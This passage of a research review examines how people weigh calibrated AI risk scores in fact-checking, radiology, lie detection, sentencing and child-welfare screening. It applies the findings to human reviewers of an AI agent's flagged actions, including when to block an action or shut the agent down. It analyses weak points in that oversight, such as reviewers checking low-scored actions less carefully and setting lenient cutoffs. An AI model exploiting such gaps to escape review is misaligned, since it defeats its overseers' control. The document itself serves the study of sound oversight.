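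The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o without internet access. The researchers calibrated its scores by replacing each one with the share of statements at that score that were true. They told participants that the scores were calibrated and tested whether participants understood this. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct answer and had a chance to win another $20. That chance rose with the accuracy of their probabilities. After every statement, they saw the right answer beside their own and the AI's.

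Participants classified 73.5% of the statements correctly, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have achieved by always following the AI. But they did better than the AI on some statements and worse on others. When the score was 0.5, which favored neither answer, they were right 62% of the time. When it was below 0.33 or above 0.69, as it was for just over half of the statements, they did worse than if they had followed it. At a score of 0.81, for instance, they were right about 79% of the time, against 81% for following the AI.

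Because the scores were calibrated, this is strong evidence of under-response. A participant who knew nothing about a statement could be right 81% of the time by agreeing with a score of 0.81, and any knowledge they had should only help. The researchers also tested a formula that combined the AI's score with the participant's final report. It got 75.3% right, which implies that at least 7.7% of participants' mistakes came from combining the evidence badly. The true share could be higher, because participants may have had information that their reports did not reveal.

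### Under-response without timid judgment

The fact-checkers' own answers were far too extreme, even though they responded too little to extreme scores. Of the statements they called certainly false, 29% were true, and of those they called certainly true, 16% were false. The errors were worst among people who had not looked anything up.

These figures could mean that participants trusted the AI too little, or that they trusted it about the right amount but trusted themselves far too much. Either would make them overrule good scores too often. To tell which, Agarwal and colleagues needed to know what participants would have thought without the AI. They got this from a second stage with 2,000 new people, which compared five ways of dividing the work between people and the AI. In one of the five, participants saw no scores for individual statements and knew only what share of all the statements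 were true.

The researchers first used these unaided reports to work out how likely a statement was to be true given a person's own evidence. If a third of the statements that people called certainly false had turned out to be true, for example, a report of 0% would count as evidence of a 33% chance. They then adjusted for people searching less when they can see a score. Finally, they matched the unaided evidence to the reports of people who had seen the AI's score. They assumed that, among people with the same AI score, those with stronger evidence for a statement gave it a higher probability, so they matched evidence to reports by rank. This produced a rule that gives the typical report for any combination of AI score and own evidence.

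Compared with the correct rule, participants changed their reports much too much in response to their own evidence (weight *c* = 1.6) and slightly too little in response to the AI's score (weight *b* = 0.8). The researchers calculated that correcting only participants' overconfidence in their own evidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting only their neglect of the AI would raise it by 0.1. Correcting both would raise it by 2.2 points.

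This calculation assumes that everyone combines evidence the same way and that three measures of effort (time, clicks on the search link and self-reported use of sources) capture how the AI changes what people find out. If some participants were overconfident and others distrusted the AI, the calculation would blend the two groups. Still, the overconfidence is visible in the raw reports without these assumptions.

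So if a manager had noticed only that the fact-checkers often overruled confident scores, and had urged them to be bolder, that advice would have made their probabilities worse.

### What the weights do to a score of 0.97

Suppose that harmful and harmless actions are equally common and that the monitor gives an action a score of 0.97. The base-rate term in the equation is then zero, so the two experiments' different handling of it doesn't matter. The evidence from the score is 3.48 in log odds. The table shows how the reviewer's final probability of harm varies with their own reading.

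| Reviewer's own reading | Bayes' rule (*b* = 1, *c* = 1) | Radiologists' weights (0.26, 0.88) | Fact-checkers' weights (0.8, 1.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 26% | 32% |
| 30% | 93% | 54% | 81% |
| 50% (neutral) | 97% | 71% | 94% |
| 90% | 99.7% | 94% | 99.8% |

When the reviewer has no view of their own, only the weight on the score matters. The radiologists' weights then turn 97% into 71%, much as the reviewer in the first section did, while the fact-checkers' weights barely change the score. A test that showed people cases they knew nothing about would therefore find severe compression with the radiologists' weights and very little with the fact-checkers'.

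The two sets of weights give similar answers when the reviewer thinks the action is probably safe. If the reviewer's own reading is 10%, its log odds are −2.20. The radiologists' weights then give 0.26 × 3.48 − 0.88 × 2.20 = −1.03, or 26%. The fact-checkers' weights give 0.8 × 3.48 − 1.6 × 2.20 = −0.74, or 32%. Both reviewers conclude that the action is probably harmless, although the correct probability of harm is 78%.

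Radiologists and fact-checkers would need different remedies for the same mistake. Setting the radiologists' *b* to its correct value of 1, and changing nothing else, would raise 26% to 82%. The same change for the fact-checkers would raise 32% only to 49%, but correcting their *c* would raise it to 64%.

A little doubt is enough to cancel an extreme score. A reviewer who followed Bayes' rule would judge the action more likely harmless than harmful only if their own reading were below 3%. With the fact-checkers' weights, a reading below 15% is enough, and with the radiologists' weights, below 26%. Errors in weighting rarely matter when the reviewer's reading agrees with the score, because every column in the last row of the table is above 90%.

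The example assumes that the score and the reviewer's reading are independent, and it goes slightly beyond the range of the radiology estimates, which treated 0.97 as 0.95. The result also depends on how the radiologists' own evidence is measured. With the recalibrated weights of 0.60 and 0.64, a reviewer with a neutral view ends up at 89%, and one whose own reading is 10% ends up above even odds, at 66% instead of the 26% in the table.

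### Less effort when the score is extreme

People decide how hard to look for their own evidence, which we have so far treated as fixed. In the fact-checking experiment, participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's score was 1 than when it was 0.5. They also clicked the search link less often and used fewer outside sources.

Some of this reduction in searching is sensible, because a search is unlikely to change the answer when a calibrated score makes a statement almost certain. The reduction also did only limited damage to what people knew. Agarwal and colleagues compared participants who saw the scores with those who did not. For statements with scores below 0.25, seeing the score made a person's own evidence 2.7 percentage points less likely to point to the right answer. They found no clear effect for other statements. The researchers suggest the effect differed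 because low scores, which were rare in this database, may have surprised people more.

Reviewers who look less closely should give their own impression less weight, but the fact-checkers still gave theirs too much. Reviewers can therefore put in less effort and still under-respond to the AI's score. A quick decision doesn't prove that a reviewer deferred to the AI, because they may have formed an impression in a few seconds and preferred it to the score.

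If reviewers of flagged actions behave in the same way, they will examine an action least closely when its score is most extreme. That saves time when the monitor is right. But when a harmful action gets a score of 0.02, a careful reviewer may be the only one who could catch it, and the low score discourages care. The radiologists took about 4% longer, on average, when they had the AI's predictions, so they did not cut their effort in this way.

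### Whether fixed weights describe people

Both experiments summarize behavior with weights that don't depend on a person's prior belief, so a given piece of AI evidence always shifts log odds by the same amount. A message that moves someone from 50% to 65% would move someone who starts at 5% only to about 9%. People should therefore change their probabilities most when their starting views are middling and least when they are nearly certain.

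Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) found a different pattern in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, where the DGP, or data-generating process, is the unknown way an AI arrives at its advice. They showed 377 people photographs of faces and asked for the probability that each person was over 21. An AI assistant then classified the person as more likely over or under 21, and participants could revise their answer. This produced 60,252 pairs of beliefs from before and after the advice.

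People moved a long way toward the advice when it contradicted a nearly certain view. They moved less when their view had been in the middle, and hardly at all when the advice confirmed a view they held strongly. After the advice "more likely over 21", average revisions were indistinguishable from zero for people whose initial answer was above about 62%. People at 62% had plenty of room to go higher, so the upper limit of the scale does not explain why they didn't.

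Two other models predicted these revisions better than the weighted log-odds equation. In one, people move part of the way toward a typical belief that fits the advice. In the other, they move part of the way toward the nearest belief that fits the advice, and don't move if their own belief already fits. Under this second model, someone who already puts the chance at 80% and hears "more likely over 21" keeps the same estimate, even though Bayes' rule would normally raise it.

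This result applies less clearly to risk scores because the participants received words rather than numbers. Being told only "more likely over 21" gives someone who is already 80% sure little reason to go higher, while a score of 0.97 gives them a specific reason. Participants also varied, and only 47% passed the test for a point at which revisions stop. In the radiology experiment, where people did see probabilities, Agarwal and colleagues found that a more flexible equation gave nearly the same boundary between treating and not treating as the simple one.

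If the pattern did carry over to a monitor that shows only a warning label, reviewers would respond more to a label that contradicted their view than to one that agreed with it. The estimated *b* would then depend on how often the reviewer and the monitor disagreed in a particular test, so a weight estimated from one set of cases could mislead when applied to another.

### Why professionals and amateurs may differ

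The two sets of weights come from people with very different training. In the fact-checking paper, Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals tend to know their own abilities but distrust advice, while amateurs overestimate their abilities but are more open to advice. This is plausible, since radiologists have years of practice reading X-rays, while someone checking a claim about an unfamiliar football club may not realize how easily they can misread a web page.

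However, the experiments differed in many ways besides expertise. The radiologists and their AI looked at the same image, so their evidence overlapped a good deal. The fact-checkers' own evidence overlapped much less with GPT-4o's, with a correlation of 0.20 among false statements and 0.13 among true ones. The fact-checkers also saw the right answer after each statement, so they could learn how reliable the scores were.

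Another difference is that the researchers calibrated reviewers' own evidence before estimating the weights in the fact-checking experiment, but not in the main radiology analysis. The closest comparison is therefore between the fact-checkers' 0.8 and 1.6 and the radiologists' recalibrated 0.60 and 0.64. There, the radiologists still gave their own evidence far less weight than the fact-checkers did, which supports half of the hypothesis, but the gap in the weight they gave the AI is much smaller than the original 0.26 suggests. A proper test would give professionals and amateurs the same cases and AI.

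Not all professionals know how accurate they are, either. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalyzed the data from the same 227 radiologists, using 15 conditions instead of two. He compared each radiologist's average confidence with how often they agreed with the experts. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence matched their accuracy more closely gained more from the AI. An improvement of one standard deviation in that match was associated with an extra gain of 0.49 percentage points, nearly as large as the average gain of 0.52 points across all radiologists. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the association weakened and was no longer statistically significant under some other measures of calibration. But it is consistent with the fact-checking result, since people who misjudge their own accuracy are poorly placed to decide when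 to overrule an AI.

The experiments also capture only a short period of use. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists across more than 100,000 scans as their hospital system introduced an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lung. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. When the AI found no embolism, they agreed 97% of the time.

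The fall from 30% to 12% shows that professionals' response to an AI can change greatly with use. It does not show whether they became more accurate, because a radiologist who stopped checking would also agree with the AI more often. The averages also hide large differences between radiologists. Some rejected half of the AI's positive findings, while others accepted nearly all. In the earlier experiment, 48% of radiologists became more accurate with the AI's help, even though average accuracy did not improve. If an organization applied the same correction to all its reviewers, some would move closer to giving the AI's score the right weight, and others would overshoot it.

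The fact-checkers saw scores from a model that was already old by 2026. Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, if people responded to any given score as they had in 2024. On a sample of 5,000 statements, the newer model with web access was right 86.4% of the time by itself, but people who saw its scores and made the final decision would be right only 83.0% of the time. The same calculation for GPT-4o put people slightly ahead of the AI, at 74.1% against 73.3%. A better model gives more scores near 0 and 1, which people overruled too often. The estimate for the newer model may be too pessimistic, because people may learn to trust a better AI more. If they don't, they will lose more accuracy by under-responding to its scores as the AI improves.

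## How people respond to high-risk scores in lie detection, courts and child welfare

A high risk score about a person is like an accusation, and someone who acts on it may refuse an insurance claim, jail a defendant or send a social worker to a family's home. People might therefore resist high scores more than low ones, which would pull mainly the high end of the scale toward the middle. The most direct evidence for this is a recent experiment on lie detection. Older studies of courts and child welfare often found the opposite, and in several of them people departed from a score for reasons other than doubting it.

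### An invented lie detector

Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, gave people verdicts from a fictitious AI lie detector. Each participant read ten short accounts of operations, car accidents and missed work deadlines, half of which contained lies. A note explained why the writer might have lied, for instance to get more money from an insurer. The detector's verdict appeared on a slider from −50 (a lie) to +50 (the truth), and participants answered on an identical slider that started at 0. The researchers told half the participants that the detector was 54% accurate and the other half that it was 89% accurate, and its verdicts were right about that often. Its confidence had five levels, from "indecisive" (less than 10 points from the middle) to "very confident" (at least 40 points from it). The researchers analyzed responses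 from 373 people after excluding 120 others, nearly all for failing attention checks.

When the detector called an account a lie, people rated it 19.4 points more truthful than the detector did, on average. When the detector called it true, they rated it 5.3 points less truthful. Both gaps were smaller with the accurate detector (17.0 and 2.7 points) than with the weak one (21.8 and 7.8). The gaps also grew with the detector's confidence, although the researchers had predicted that people would stay closer to an accurate detector when it was more confident. For the accurate detector, the average gap was 8 points for an indecisive accusation and 26 for a very confident one.

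People who saw the accurate detector's verdicts also gave ratings that separated truth from lies less well than the detector did alone. Loconte and colleagues measured this using the area under the curve, as in the radiology experiment. The detector scored 0.90 and the people scored 0.76. With the weak detector, people scored 0.57 and the detector 0.54, a difference that could be due to chance.

### What distance from the score can show

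Someone who ignores the detector and leaves the slider at 0 every time will be about 5 points away from an indecisive accusation and 45 points away from a very confident one. A gap that grows with the detector's confidence therefore doesn't show that confidence puts people off. It would show that only if people rated accounts as more truthful when the detector's accusations were more confident.

The reported gaps allow a check. Adding each average gap to the middle of the detector's range gives people's own average ratings:

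| Detector's rating | People's rating, 54% accurate detector | People's rating, 89% accurate detector |
|---|---|---|
| −45 (very confident lie) | −6 | −19 |
| −35 | −7 | −9 |
| −25 | −3 | −10 |
| −15 | +1 | −3 |
| −5 (indecisive) | +1 | +3 |
| +5 (indecisive) | +11 | +13 |
| +15 | +15 | +19 |
| +25 | +14 | +21 |
| +35 | +22 | +26 |
| +45 (very confident truth) | +22 | +30 |

With the accurate detector, people became more suspicious as its accusations became more confident, but their suspicion rose less than its confidence did. With the weak detector, their suspicion leveled off but never clearly fell. These ratings show that people under-responded to confident accusations, so "reject" in the paper's title is too strong a word for the average response. The researchers' own analysis of absolute distances supports this, since confidence made no significant difference to those distances when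 the detector was accurate.

The slider can also be read as a probability, roughly as the researchers intended, so that −45 means a 95% chance of a lie. The averages then imply a score weight *b* of about 1 for indecisive verdicts. For very confident verdicts, the weight falls to about 0.4 with the accurate detector and 0.2 with the weak one. These figures are rough because they come from group averages, but Augenblick and colleagues also found, using cards, that the weight falls as the evidence gets stronger.

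The objection weakens the finding that people treat accusations and clearances differently, but does not eliminate it. An equal pull of about 12 points toward the middle, plus a lean of about 7 points toward honesty, would produce both the 19.4-point gap for accusations and the 5.3-point gap for clearances. Someone who ignored the detector but assumed that most people are honest would also show unequal gaps. People did lean toward honesty, but they seem to have done so for every account, not especially for confident accusations. Between the accurate detector's indecisive and very confident verdicts, their ratings moved 21 points for accusations and 17 points for clearances, so they responded at least as much to growing confidence in a lie as to growing confidence in the truth. They responded less to accusations only with the weak detector, by 6 points against 11. The statistical result behind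 this difference between detectors disappeared when the researchers put the excluded participants back in.

The effect of stated accuracy also holds, because people who ignored the detector would have given the same ratings whatever accuracy they were told. The fall from 0.90 to 0.76 holds as well, because it depends on how people ranked the accounts rather than on how far their ratings were from the detector's. But the experiment's design made some of this loss hard to avoid. Loconte and colleagues assigned the confidence levels at random, so the accurate detector was right about 89% of the time even when it was "indecisive". Participants had no way of knowing this, so someone who treated an indecisive verdict as little better than chance and relied on their own reading was using the display sensibly, but still lost accuracy.

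Because the detectors' confidence was unrelated to whether they were right, the best rating was the same at every confidence level. If people could not detect lies themselves, which is close to what earlier research suggests, they should have rated the accurate detector's accusations at about −39 and its clearances at about +39. Their ratings of −19 and +30 for very confident verdicts were both too cautious, especially for accusations. For the weak detector, which was barely better than chance, the best ratings were about −4 and +4. People rated its very confident accusations at −6, which is almost right. Their main error was trusting its clearances too much, rating the very confident ones at +22.

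### Why people might soften an accusation

Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume honesty by default. According to communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, lies are rare and come mostly from a few prolific liars, so people become suspicious only when they have a strong reason. In the equation from the first section, this assumption corresponds to a low base rate for lies. It would be a mistake in this experiment, where half of the accounts contained lies, but participants knew only that there were some of each. Outside the laboratory, it might be correct.

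People may also hesitate because a false accusation has social consequences. These should affect whether they accuse someone, not how likely they think a lie is, but a person moving a slider may mix the two. The experiment collected only one number per account, so it cannot separate them. It also gave participants little reason to worry about consequences, because nobody told them what would happen to a writer they accused, and their pay didn't depend on accuracy.

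The third suggestion is that people overrate their own skill. After the task, participants compared their performance with the detector's on a scale from 1 to 10, with higher numbers favoring themselves. The average was 6.0 even among those told the detector was 89% accurate. People who rated themselves more highly also tended to differ more from the detector (a correlation of 0.34), although disagreeing with it might have influenced their ratings. Overrating one's own skill would make the own-evidence weight *c* too high, as it did for the fact-checkers. This explains why people departed from the detector in both directions, but not why they leaned toward judgments of honesty.

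Whether the result extends to AI agents depends partly on these causes. Reviewers may not assume a coding agent is honest or feel awkward accusing it, but they can overrate their own reading of a command just as easily.

People who are reluctant to accuse others on their own can also rely too much on an algorithm's accusations. Loconte and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by von Schenk and others in which people were less willing to accuse without an algorithm's support. Those who chose to see its prediction were more likely to follow an accusation than those who saw it automatically. People who ask for a prediction may already be suspicious, so choosing to see it may not have caused the difference.

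### Beliefs about who will be arrested again

Crime prediction allows a cleaner test of under-response, because researchers can ensure that people know nothing the score leaves out. For *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) recruited 531 people online to judge 40 offenders each from Pennsylvania court records. Participants read a short description of each offender, estimated the probability of another arrest within three years, and gave a yes-or-no prediction. For 25 of the offenders, they could also see the estimate of a simple statistical tool that was right about 66% of the time. The researchers told them that the tool was well calibrated and used all the information in the description and more.

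Participants therefore had almost no reason to disagree with the tool. Yet those who gave an estimate before seeing the tool's moved only 37% of the way toward it, on average. The typical gap between their estimate and the tool's fell from 18.8 percentage points to 13.3, and they changed their yes-or-no prediction in only 10% of cases. This is good evidence that participants adjusted their beliefs too little, although carelessness may explain part of the effect, since the median participant spent about ten seconds on each case.

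People who committed to their own estimate before seeing the tool's ended up 17% closer to the tool's estimate than people who saw it immediately. The researchers had expected the opposite, because first impressions often act as an anchor.

Here people tended to predict re-arrest too often. In the full sample, participants predicted it for 59% of the offenders and the tool for about 30%, while 42% were arrested again. When participants themselves put the probability below 50%, they still predicted re-arrest 26% of the time. When they put it above 50%, they predicted no re-arrest only 9% of the time. The payment rule treated both errors equally, so the best strategy was to predict re-arrest only above 50%. Inferring participants' beliefs from their yes-or-no answers would therefore overstate how likely they thought re-arrest was.

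A low rate of agreement with an AI does not prove under-response either. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), Daish, Dix and colleagues asked 48 Americans to grant or deny parole to candidates whose profiles were based on real criminal records. An AI gave a written recommendation to grant or deny, without a score. Participants agreed with it 58.9% of the time, or 56.6% when a chart showed how biased the AI supposedly was, a difference that could be due to chance.

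Agreement of 59% reflects mild over-reliance on the recommendations rather than distrust. The researchers made exactly half of the recommendations correct, so someone who ignored them would have agreed about 50% of the time. The extra 9 points are what would result if people followed the advice blindly in about 18% of cases and ignored it in the rest. Because the advice contained no information, any influence it had was over-reliance. Participants' decisions matched the candidates' later behavior about 60% of the time, with or without the advice.

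### Costs and mercy in court

A judge can fully believe a risk score and still not act on it. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) reports an experiment designed to separate people's beliefs about risk from their decisions. In 2020, the researchers assigned 2,140 Americans recruited online to one of two settings, pretrial detention or government loans for home improvements. Some people estimated the risk in each case and others made the decision, with or without a score. The researchers used the average estimate for each case to approximate what the decision-makers believed.

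In the pretrial setting, the score made decisions more sensitive to risk. Every 10-point rise in perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention by 1.82 without the score and by 2.39 with it. Seeing the score lowered the chance of detention by 6.3 percentage points at a perceived risk of 30% and raised it by 8.7 points at 60%. So when people turned their beliefs about risk into decisions, the score had the opposite effect to compression. Some of the change may come from the method, however. If a score makes people agree more about the risk, the average estimate becomes a better guide to each person's belief, and decisions will seem to follow risk more closely.

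That problem would not explain the loan results. The score lowered the perceived risk of default from 38.5% to 24.3% and made the estimates more accurate, but the share of loans that people refused hardly changed, from 22.1% to 23.1%. The score also made people more averse to risk, which roughly canceled out the effect of the lower perceived risk, so the decisions alone would wrongly suggest that people had ignored the score. At a perceived risk of 30%, people who saw scores refused 18.8% of loans, compared with 8.7% for people who did not.

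Real judges also care about things other than risk. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) studied Virginia, where courts began using risk scores in sentencing in the early 2000s. A low enough score led to a recommendation against jail or prison for nonviolent offenders, and a high enough score allowed a longer sentence for sex offenders. Defendants just above and just below a cutoff should be nearly alike, so a jump in sentences at the cutoff shows the effect of the recommendation.

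Nonviolent offenders who had just qualified for leniency were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who had just missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Sex offenders just above their cutoff were 6 percentage points more likely to be locked up than those just below it, and their sentences were 34% longer. Judges therefore responded to both low and high scores. The sizes of the two responses can't be fairly compared, because the defendants and the rules were so different.

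Even so, fewer than half of the nonviolent offenders whom the tool recommended for leniency received it. Judges also tended to spare young defendants despite their high scores. Youth is one of the best predictors of reoffending, but courts have long treated it as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less to blame. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that using the scores raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and would have raised it by 15 points if judges had always followed the recommendations.

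This leniency toward young defendants would look like compression on a plot of sentences against scores. Training judges to trust the score more would not remove it, because they may already believe that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend. The researchers found no robust evidence that the scores reduced reoffending. In the journal version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) again conclude that judges' systematic departures from the scores suggest they had other goals.

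The seriousness of the crime also affects sentencing. Fogliato and colleagues found that Pennsylvania judges incarcerated 68% of people convicted of drug felonies and 21% of those convicted of drug misdemeanors. The two groups had almost the same re-arrest rates, 47% and 45%, so even a score that perfectly predicted re-arrest would not predict these sentences.

Other departures come from how a mistake would affect the person who makes it. Judges in Virginia told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than locking up someone who would not have reoffended. This may help explain why judges in several American jurisdictions, as Green and Chen report, mostly overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial. In the lie-detection experiment, people resisted verdicts of lying more than verdicts of honesty. The difference may arise because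 a judge who frees a dangerous defendant could lose an election, while a participant who believes a liar faces no penalty.

A recommendation can also shift blame away from the judge. The economist Albright compared Kentucky bail cases in which judges received an algorithm's recommendation with cases in which they did not. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. Judges could already see the algorithm's predictions, so the recommendation probably did more to protect them from criticism than to change their view of the defendant. In Virginia, sentences for sex offenders fell overall after the state introduced risk scores, even though the scores could only justify longer sentences. Stevenson and Doleac similarly suggest that a low score may have given judges political cover to be lenient.

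### What child-welfare screeners knew

People may also depart from a score because they know something it doesn't include. A computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided a rare test outside the laboratory. In August 2016, the county's child-welfare hotline introduced a risk tool to help staff decide which calls to investigate. Staff saw a score from 1 to 20, based on records of the family's contact with public services. If the tool predicted a high enough risk that a child would be removed from home, it marked the call for mandatory investigation, which staff could override only with a supervisor's approval. For some time, the fault gave the tool wrong inputs, so some calls received scores that were too high or too low.

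De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had seen. Their data cover 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017. The tool clearly influenced decisions. Staff continued to investigate about 45% of calls, but they chose more of the highest-risk ones and fewer of the low- and moderate-risk ones. Before the tool was introduced, staff investigated 58% of the calls that qualified for a mandatory mark, and afterward they investigated 71%.

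But staff did not always follow the scores. They investigated only 66% of the calls that the tool marked as mandatory, and 57% of those it had marked by mistake. They were better at spotting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. When a call should have been marked as mandatory, staff were about equally likely to investigate it however low the displayed score was.

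Much of the staff's apparent under-response to the displayed scores was a response to real risk. They investigated about 30% of the calls with the lowest displayed scores, but very few of the calls whose recalculated scores were that low. These overrides would look like under-response to a researcher who had only the displayed scores and the decisions.

The investigators' findings support this. Among families with displayed scores between 11 and 15, they opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. This evidence covers only the calls that staff chose to investigate, and nobody knows what happened in the other homes. The recalculated score is a better estimate of risk than the displayed one, but it can still be wrong.

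Screeners were worse at correcting scores that were too high than scores that were too low. Outside the highest range, they investigated families with overestimated scores about as often as families with correct ones. That could be over-reliance on the score, or a reasonable preference for visiting a family unnecessarily over missing an endangered child. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe an older study of Maryland courts, where clerical errors had produced wrong sentencing recommendations. Judges tended to accept recommendations that were mistakenly low for violent offenses but to discount those that were mistakenly high. Screeners and judges caught errors in opposite directions, and a general tendency to pull scores toward the middle would not produce either pattern.

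The screeners could correct the tool because they heard the call and could look up the family's records, including entries the fault had turned into zeros. They had also learned to do the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether people who had always worked with a score would notice as many mistakes.

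## When a compressed judgment changes the decision

Compression changes a decision only when it moves a judgment across the decision threshold. A reviewer who turns a score of 0.99 into a judgment of 0.91 will usually still block the action. Whether compression makes a reviewer too strict or too lenient depends on whether the threshold is above or below the anchor, the value toward which they pull scores.

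### Where the threshold comes from

Suppose that allowing a harmful action costs *M*, blocking a harmless one costs *B*, and correct decisions cost nothing. If the probability of harm is *p*, allowing the action has an expected cost of *pM* and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*B*. Blocking is cheaper when

$$p \;>\; \frac{B}{B+M}$$

If a missed harm is 19 times as bad as a needless block, the threshold is 0.05, so the reviewer should block many actions that are probably harmless. For a drastic step, such as shutting an agent down in the middle of important work, acting needlessly may be the worse mistake. If a needless shutdown is 19 times as bad as leaving a harmful agent running, the threshold is 0.95. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of methods for making predicted probabilities accurate, gives the same formula with an example in which false alarms are four times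 as bad as misses, so the threshold is 0.8.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to find the ratio of benefit to harm that a threshold implies. American heart guidelines from 2013 recommend cholesterol-lowering statins for people whose ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease is above 7.5%. Mishra, McClelland and colleagues (2021) point out in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* that this threshold implies that the benefit to someone who would otherwise fall ill is about 12 times the harm to someone who would not.

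### The cutoff moves away from the anchor

Take a reviewer who has a calibrated score and no evidence of their own. In log odds, their judgment lies between the score and the anchor, with weight *b* on the score and 1 − *b* on the anchor. If *T* is the log odds of the correct threshold and *A* is the log odds of the anchor, they act only when the score *s* satisfies

$$\ln\frac{s}{1-s} \;>\; T + \frac{1-b}{b}\,(T-A)$$

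The last term is the error. If the threshold is above the anchor, the reviewer waits for too high a score before acting and is too lenient. If it is below the anchor, the reviewer acts on too low a score and is too strict. If the threshold equals the anchor, even severe compression doesn't change the decision.

With *b* = 0.5 and an anchor of 0.5, a reviewer perceives a score of 0.99 as 0.91 and a score of 0.01 as 0.09. If the anchor is 0.01 instead, the reviewer perceives a score of 0.20 as 0.048. The table shows the score above which each reviewer acts.

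| Correct threshold | Cutoff with an anchor of 0.5 | Cutoff with an anchor of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| 0.95 | 0.997 | 0.99997 |

In the first row, the same amount of compression produces opposite errors. One reviewer blocks nearly everything, while the other allows an action whose risk is four times the threshold. In the last row, both reviewers are too lenient, because both anchors are below 0.95. Neither would shut down an agent that a monitor scored as 99% likely to be harmful.

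Mishra and colleagues prove a general version of this for risk scores. Among adjustments that never reverse the order of two cases, one that calibrates the score at the decision threshold leads to the best decisions. Errors elsewhere on the scale don't make the decisions worse as long as they don't move a score across the threshold.

The size of the error depends heavily on *b*. With an anchor of 0.01 and a threshold of 0.05, the cutoff is 0.07 for the fact-checkers' weight of 0.8 and 0.85 for the radiologists' weight of 0.26. For a base rate of 0.01, the formula that Augenblick and colleagues fitted to their card experiments gives a cutoff of 0.09 with the 2021 values and 0.14 with the 2024 values. These two cutoffs are within the range of evidence the card players saw, unlike the earlier extrapolation to a score of 0.97.

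As in the court studies, we can't tell from decisions alone whether reviewers are compressing the scores or have a different view of how bad each kind of error is. A reviewer who blocks actions scored above 0.22 behaves exactly like one who believes every score but thinks a missed harm is only 3.6 times as bad as a needless block. A cutoff of 0.003 would imply that a missed harm is 361 times as bad.

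### Which anchor people use

People who have little idea what to expect may start by treating every possibility as equally likely. Enke and Graeber tested this in an early version of their study by changing the number of possibilities. In one problem, bag A had a 70% chance of being chosen and bag B had a 30% chance. Other participants saw the same problem with bag B's 30% divided among nine bags with identical contents. This left the correct probability for bag A unchanged, but an equal split now gave it 10% instead of 50%. Across such problems, estimates for bag A averaged 3.75 percentage points lower with ten bags, and the drop was larger among people who were less sure of their answers.

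This shows that the anchor can move, but an equal split seems to only partly determine it. Across these problems, estimates rose by 0.64 points for every one-point rise in the correct answer, which leaves a weight of about 0.36 for the anchor. If the anchor had moved from 50% to 10%, estimates should have fallen by about 14 points.

People who know the base rate appear to use it. In the 2024 card experiment, where participants could see the number of decks, Augenblick and colleagues estimated the weight on the base rate at 0.98, almost exactly right. In their theory, the anchor is the belief that evidence of typical strength would produce. For a base rate of 0.01 and the switching point from the 2021 experiment, that belief is about 0.02 when the evidence points to harm. This is below a threshold of 0.05, so the reviewer would still be too lenient.

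Experience is a third possible source of the anchor. Bastianello and Imas propose that people start with an expectation about the strength of evidence, based on past cases, and adjust it only partly. Reviewers mostly see flagged actions, so they may come to expect harm at the rate they find in those actions. If a tenth of them are harmful, the anchor could be about 0.10. With *b* = 0.5, a reviewer with this anchor would block actions scored above 0.024, which is moderately too strict.

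None of these experiments used risk scores, so we can only guess at the anchor reviewers use. It most plausibly depends on what they know. A new reviewer who has to choose between "harmful" and "harmless" without knowing how common harm is may start near one half, while one who knows that harm is rare will start much lower. If so, telling reviewers the base rate could make them too lenient instead of too strict, unless it also raised *b*.

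### A queue of 1,000 actions

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful, and a reviewer decides whether to block each one. The monitor's scores are calibrated, and the reviewer has no other information about the risk. A missed harm is 19 times as bad as a needless block, so the correct threshold for blocking is 0.05. We compare a reviewer who believes the scores with two who have *b* = 0.5 and different anchors, and we assume that none of them makes random errors. We invented the distribution of scores.

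| Score | Actions | Harmful | No compression | Anchor of 0.5 | Anchor of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 500 | 1 | allow | allow | allow |
| 0.004 | 250 | 1 | allow | block | allow |
| 0.005 | 200 | 1 | allow | block | allow |
| 0.04 | 25 | 1 | allow | block | allow |
| 0.10 | 10 | 1 | block | block | allow |
| 0.20 | 10 | 2 | block | block | allow |
| 0.60 | 5 | 3 | block | block | block |

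The next table counts the results and adds two simple policies for comparison. The unit of cost is one needless block.

| Reviewer or policy | Blocked | Harms stopped | Harms missed | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 25 | 6 | 4 | 19 | 95 |
| Anchor of 0.5 | 500 | 9 | 1 | 491 | 510 |
| Anchor of 0.01 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 2 | 135 |
| Allow everything | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 190 |
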